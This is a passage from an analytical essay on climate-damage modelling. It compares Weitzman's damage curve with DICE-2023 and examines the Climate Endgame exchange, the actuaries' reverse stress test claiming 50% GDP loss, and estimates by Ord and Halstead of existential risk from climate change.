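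Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up closer than their exchange suggests. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman still considered such analysis indispensable for organizing information, and wanted economists to present it under many different assumptions about the extremes.

### A steeper damage curve

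A fat-tailed temperature distribution adds little to expected losses if the damage function assigns small losses to extreme warming. In the version of DICE current when Weitzman wrote his reply, 10°C of warming cut output by 19%. Weitzman calculated that if this happened two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to lowering annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. Yet a study he cites finds that with 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where heat and humidity exceeded what the human body can survive for six hours at least once a year. Nordhaus never intended the damage function for such temperatures, but a model that averages over extreme outcomes needs a loss estimate for them.

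In 2012 Weitzman proposed an alternative:

D = 1 − 1 ÷ [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

The squared term produces most of the damage at low temperatures, and the last term produces most of it above about 4°C. Cai explains that Weitzman added the last term to avoid implausibly low damage at high temperatures, and chose it so that 6°C of warming halves output. The 50% loss is Weitzman's judgment rather than an estimate from data.

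| Warming | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5°C | 8.7% | 24.6% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 10°C | 34.7% | 96.7% |

The damage curves are almost the same up to 3°C, where most of the evidence lies, so studies of present-day damage cannot distinguish between them.

Suppose there is a 95% chance of 3°C and a 5% chance of 6°C. The average loss is 3.6% with the DICE function and 5.3% with Weitzman's. People who dislike risk would accept a somewhat larger certain loss to avoid the gamble. With risk aversion η, the equivalent certain loss is

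Equivalent loss = 1 − [average of (1 − D)^(1 − η)]^(1/(1 − η))

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion (η) of 1.5, the certainty-equivalent loss is 3.6% of output under DICE and 6.6% under Weitzman's curve. Risk aversion adds almost nothing under DICE because even the bad outcome leaves 87.5% of output.

Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that the IPCC describes anything with a probability of up to 5% as "extremely unlikely", and that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes or death in a given year, fall in that range.

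The next table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of probability from 3°C to 10°C of warming, and the effect of higher risk aversion.

| Chances of 3°C, 6°C and 10°C | Risk aversion | Equivalent loss, DICE-2023 | Equivalent loss, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5%, 0% | 1.5 | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| 95%, 5%, 0% | 3 | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| 94%, 5%, 1% | 1.5 | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| 94%, 5%, 1% | 3 | 4.2% | 69% |

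Under DICE the four answers are nearly the same. Under Weitzman's curve they range from 7% to 69%, and the largest comes from a one-in-100 chance of 10°C warming. Weitzman described this sensitivity to assumptions, and it appears here even without infinite values or fat-tailed distributions. It requires a combination of a steep damage curve, some chance of very high temperatures and fairly strong risk aversion. Warming of 10°C would lie centuries ahead, so discounting would shrink its contribution considerably.

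### Policy when the damage curve is uncertain

According to Cai, Dietz and Stern significantly raised the social cost of carbon in DICE by using a damage curve like Weitzman's. The effect is largest late in the run or when climate sensitivity is high. At 3.6°C, the warming that DICE projects for 2100 under current policies, Weitzman's curve gives a loss of 5.7%, compared with 4.5% for DICE's own curve. At 5.4°C, which the 2023 working paper projects for 2150, the losses are 34% and 10%. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference this century in a run that uses a single central estimate of climate sensitivity.

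Standard DICE does not include uncertainty. Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek built a version called DSICE, in which economic growth varies at random and warming above a threshold can trigger an irreversible loss of output at an unknown time. DSICE also separates aversion to risk from aversion to inequality between generations, which DICE combines in one number. Cai reports that greater risk aversion always raises the social cost of carbon in the runs with tipping risk. The social cost is well above the DICE value before a tipping point and drops at once when one occurs, because there is no longer a disaster to prevent. A later version with five interacting tipping points raised the initial social cost nearly eightfold, while Dietz, Rising and colleagues found a 25% increase when they modeled the physics of eight tipping points. The gap shows how much the estimate depends on whether a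 modeler assumes the size of the loss or calculates it from its causes.

DSICE keeps its averages finite by replacing the bell curves for growth shocks with a limited set of possible values. This is a reasonable way to solve the model, but Weitzman worried about this kind of cutoff and would ask how much the results change when it moves.

Rennels and colleagues also average over uncertain quantities, but only within each of their 100 models. The best policies for the separate models vary widely. The strictest ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2040, about 80% do so only after 2050, and 30% only after 2100. The worst regret is about 15 times as large when a policy allows about 500 billion tons of carbon too much as when it allows the same amount too little. Average regret is four times as large.

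Their preferred policy minimizes the largest regret, so it depends on which models are included. Adding one with Weitzman's curve and a very high climate sensitivity could change the worst case, just as moving the floor on consumption changes the answer in his theorem. Averaged over the uncertainty within each model, peak warming under the policy is 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. In that range, the DICE function and Weitzman's curve differ by less than half a percentage point of output.

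## Whether income losses can represent a global catastrophe

A damage function projects an economic collapse only if its designer builds one in. Weitzman's curve halves output at 6°C of warming because Weitzman chose that point. The DICE-2023 curve reaches the same loss at about 12°C (0.003467 × 12² ≈ 0.5), and people would still be no poorer than they are today, because the model projects that income would otherwise have at least doubled by then.

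### Growth that warming can't stop

In DICE, warming never slows productivity growth. Suppose income per person would grow by 2% a year without warming, reaching 33 times its 2024 level by 2200. If the world were 12°C hotter by then, warming would halve that income, and lower investment would raise the loss to about 63%. The average person would still be 12 times as rich as today. With growth of 1% a year, the average person would be twice as rich as today.

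Income falls from one year to the next only if the additional climate damage exceeds economic growth. At 3°C on the DICE damage curve, offsetting 2% annual growth would take nearly 1°C of warming every year. The world is now warming by roughly 0.25°C a decade.

Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the damage curve only up to 4°C, so it should not be used at 12°C. Continued growth in a world that hot is an assumption of the model, not a result. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of widely used risk assessments, which show growth continuing in a very hot world because the assumed growth exceeds the damage. The criticism applies well to DICE but less well to regressions with permanent growth effects, in which the economies of hot countries can shrink. Even so, among the main estimates, only the worst case of Neal and colleagues leaves the average person in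 2100 poorer than the average person today.

Income is also a poor measure of mass death. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu et al., 2022) defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's people within years or decades, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. If output and population shrank by the same proportion, income per person wouldn't change. Putting a price on the deaths doesn't solve this. GIVE values a death at about 160 times annual income per person, so losing 1% of humanity every year for 25 years would cost about 160% of world output a year, but a damage function that gives losses as a share of output can't go above 100%. There is also no reason to expect a price based on small risks to hold for the death of two billion people.

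### The exchange over *Climate Endgame*

Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ten co-authors argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They call for more research on warming of 3°C or more by 2100 and on failures that spread from one system to another.

"Climate Endgame" (Kemp et al., 2022) gives four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies and in all five mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain food, water and finance at the same time, so that failures spread between countries as they did in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It could also leave humanity unable to recover from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

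Kemp and colleagues' most concrete evidence concerns heat and food. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. With high emissions and fast population growth, about two billion would by 2070, many of them in countries that are already politically unstable. In four leading maize regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the harvest rises from 7% at 2°C to 86% at 4°C. These figures describe exposure to danger, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely a collapse is.

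Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that such outcomes deserve study but deny that researchers neglect them, noting that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 account for about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent volumes on impacts. The scenario behind the two billion figure, SSP3-7.0, assumes a coal-heavy world with no climate policy in 2100. Burgess and colleagues consider SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high case, with 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. They put the damage at about 2–15% of world GDP, and add that income per person more than doubles in most countries even in the slowest-growth scenario. They also warn that fear of catastrophe can be used to justify cruel policies, as when overpopulation scares contributed to forced sterilization and China's one-child policy.

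The objection about scenarios was good, and it has become stronger since climate scientists dropped SSP5-8.5. The argument from income is weaker. The doubling of income is an assumption of the scenario, just as growth is in DICE. The 2–15% range comes from the regression by Kahn and colleagues, and Burgess later co-wrote the preprint with Curtin that found those estimates unstable.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reply to Burgess et al* that a catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming. They divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of passing without catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one layer is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵).

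The result depends entirely on the 99% figure, which is only an illustration. At 99.9% per layer, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that failure in any one layer is enough, but high emissions kill nobody unless they lead to warming and harm. If a catastrophe required independent failures in all five layers, the chance at 99% per layer would be one in 10 billion. The true chance must lie between these extremes because failure in one layer makes failure in the next more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

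In a separate letter, *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) support the research but worry that it could make the problem look unsolvable and discourage people from acting.

### How the actuaries reached 50%

In January 2025 Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) warned that the world economy could lose half its GDP between 2070 and 2090. Trust and colleagues wrote the report behind the warning with climate scientists at the University of Exeter, but took the figure from an earlier report, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023).

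That report borrows a method from insurance called a reverse stress test, in which a firm assumes it has failed and works backward to what could have caused it. The actuaries assumed that the world would lose all of its GDP at 4°C, 5°C or 6°C of warming, and drew an S-shaped (logistic) curve up to that total loss. They also assumed about 0.3°C of warming per decade, which brings 3°C in about 2080. The table shows the 4°C and 6°C cases. The losses at 3°C are the actuaries' figures, and the other rows come from logistic curves through those points, counting a 99% loss as total.

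| | Total loss at 4°C | Total loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 2°C | 14% | 7% |
| Loss at 3°C | 80% | 30% |
| Warming that halves GDP | 2.6°C | 3.5°C |
| Year in which that happens | 2066 | 2096 |

The dates are close to the published range of 2070 to 2090. They depend on assumptions about the pace of warming and the temperature that would cause ruin, not on evidence about how economies respond to heat. If the world warms to 2.8°C by 2100, as recent projections of current policies suggest, the first curve halves GDP around 2088, and the second does not do so until well into the next century.

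The 2023 report says the date depends on the chosen settings. Later statements have tended to leave out this condition. On the IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* page, the lead author, Sandy Trust, says the method "shows a 50% GDP contraction between 2070 and 2090". But the method assumes ruin at a given temperature, so it can't show that ruin will happen.

IFoA's *Parasol Lost* (2026) credits the approach to Steve Keen and acknowledges that it doesn't model individual risks. It also claims that damage overwhelms 3% annual growth somewhere between 1.5°C and 2°C, which doesn't follow from the curves. The total loss passes 3% of GDP at about 1.5°C, but income would start to shrink only when each year's additional damage exceeded 3%. At 0.3°C of warming per decade, that happens at about 2.3°C on the first curve and 3.6°C on the second.

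The stress test makes more sense as a way to choose a limit than as a forecast. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) proposes limiting emissions the same way, by deciding what chance of the very worst case is acceptable. This rule requires estimates of which temperatures would be ruinous and how likely they are, but not of when half of GDP would be lost.

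Readers have also misunderstood a table in the 2025 report that lists 3°C of warming by 2050 and more than four billion deaths in the same row, labeled "extreme". The IFoA has since explained that the row only groups outcomes of similar severity and is not a prediction that one causes the other. Trust and colleagues did not estimate future deaths because they found too little research to base an estimate on.

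*Recalibrating climate risk*, a newer report, recommends damage functions with built-in collapse thresholds, calibrated partly by experts, and gives losses of 44–88% at 3°C as an example, according to Altiorem's summary. Such a range reflects what experts believe, as do the surveys in the pooled estimates.

### Estimates of existential risk

Philosophers of existential risk study a narrower class of disasters, those that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A famine that killed two billion people would be a catastrophe by Kemp and colleagues' definition, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

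In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. The figure is his judgment rather than the output of a model, and he wrote that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

John Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), written as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives much lower estimates. Halstead could not get the risk of extinction from the direct effects of warming above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk, mainly from war between great powers, is also about 1 in 100,000. He struggled to raise the indirect risk above 1 in 1,000, so Ord's figure is about the highest he considers defensible.

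The estimate of direct risk is based largely on physical limits. Halstead puts recoverable fossil fuels at one to three trillion tons of carbon, far less than the five to ten trillion in some older work. Burning all of them would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5°C. A runaway greenhouse effect would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than burning those fuels could produce. He puts the most likely warming under current policies at 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at about 5%.

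He also points out that the Earth has been more than 17°C hotter several times without runaway warming, and that hot periods in the last 145 million years did not bring ecological disaster. This is good evidence that life would survive, but much weaker evidence that farming and cities would, because they arose only in the stable climate of the past 12,000 years. Kemp and colleagues note that people have clustered throughout that time in places with an average temperature of around 13°C.

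The estimate of indirect risk has the least evidence behind it. Halstead modeled how crop failures could lead to civil conflict and then to war between states, but says there is essentially no literature on many of the model's inputs. *Climate change problem profile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a guess, also based on judgment, that climate change adds at most about 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks.

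A reader quoted in *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report* broadly agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it could justify more than 99.9% confidence. The objection has force because estimates of very small probabilities depend mostly on how far one trusts the reasoning. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times Halstead's best guess, even if the rest of the argument is sound.

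### Evidence that could separate the positions

Studies of food under extreme warming would help most. Halstead cites projections that the average person would eat more than today even at 4°C of warming, because farming technology keeps improving. Kemp and colleagues cite projections that large maize losses would be nearly certain in any given year at the same temperature. Both could be true, since one figure is an average and the other concerns bad years. Collapse depends on whether several major crops could fail together for years in a row, how long stocks would last, and whether governments would ban exports. Kemp and colleagues suggest testing existing models of trade and finance with standard shocks of this kind.

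The actuaries' temperature thresholds for ruin would be hard to defend if such studies found that the world could feed itself through the worst decade at 5°C or 6°C. But if they found famine on several continents at 4°C, a rising average food supply would offer little reassurance. Few studies of this kind exist for health. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% discussed extreme effects or risks such as famine and conflict.

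In some simulations, low clouds over the oceans break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million, adding 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues warn that concentrations could approach that level by 2100, but Halstead finds it hard to construct a plausible path to it. Even the high-emission current-policy run in the DICE-2023 working paper reaches only 843 parts per million by then. Halstead's case would be weaker if better cloud models showed a much lower threshold.

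The actuaries' curves can also be tested within the lifetimes of people now alive. They put losses at 7–14% at 2°C of warming, compared with 1.4% in DICE. On the steeper curve, warming from today's 1.4°C to 2°C over twenty years would reduce annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points. That might be hard to detect reliably in GDP data, but there should be some sign of it in harvests and insurance claims.
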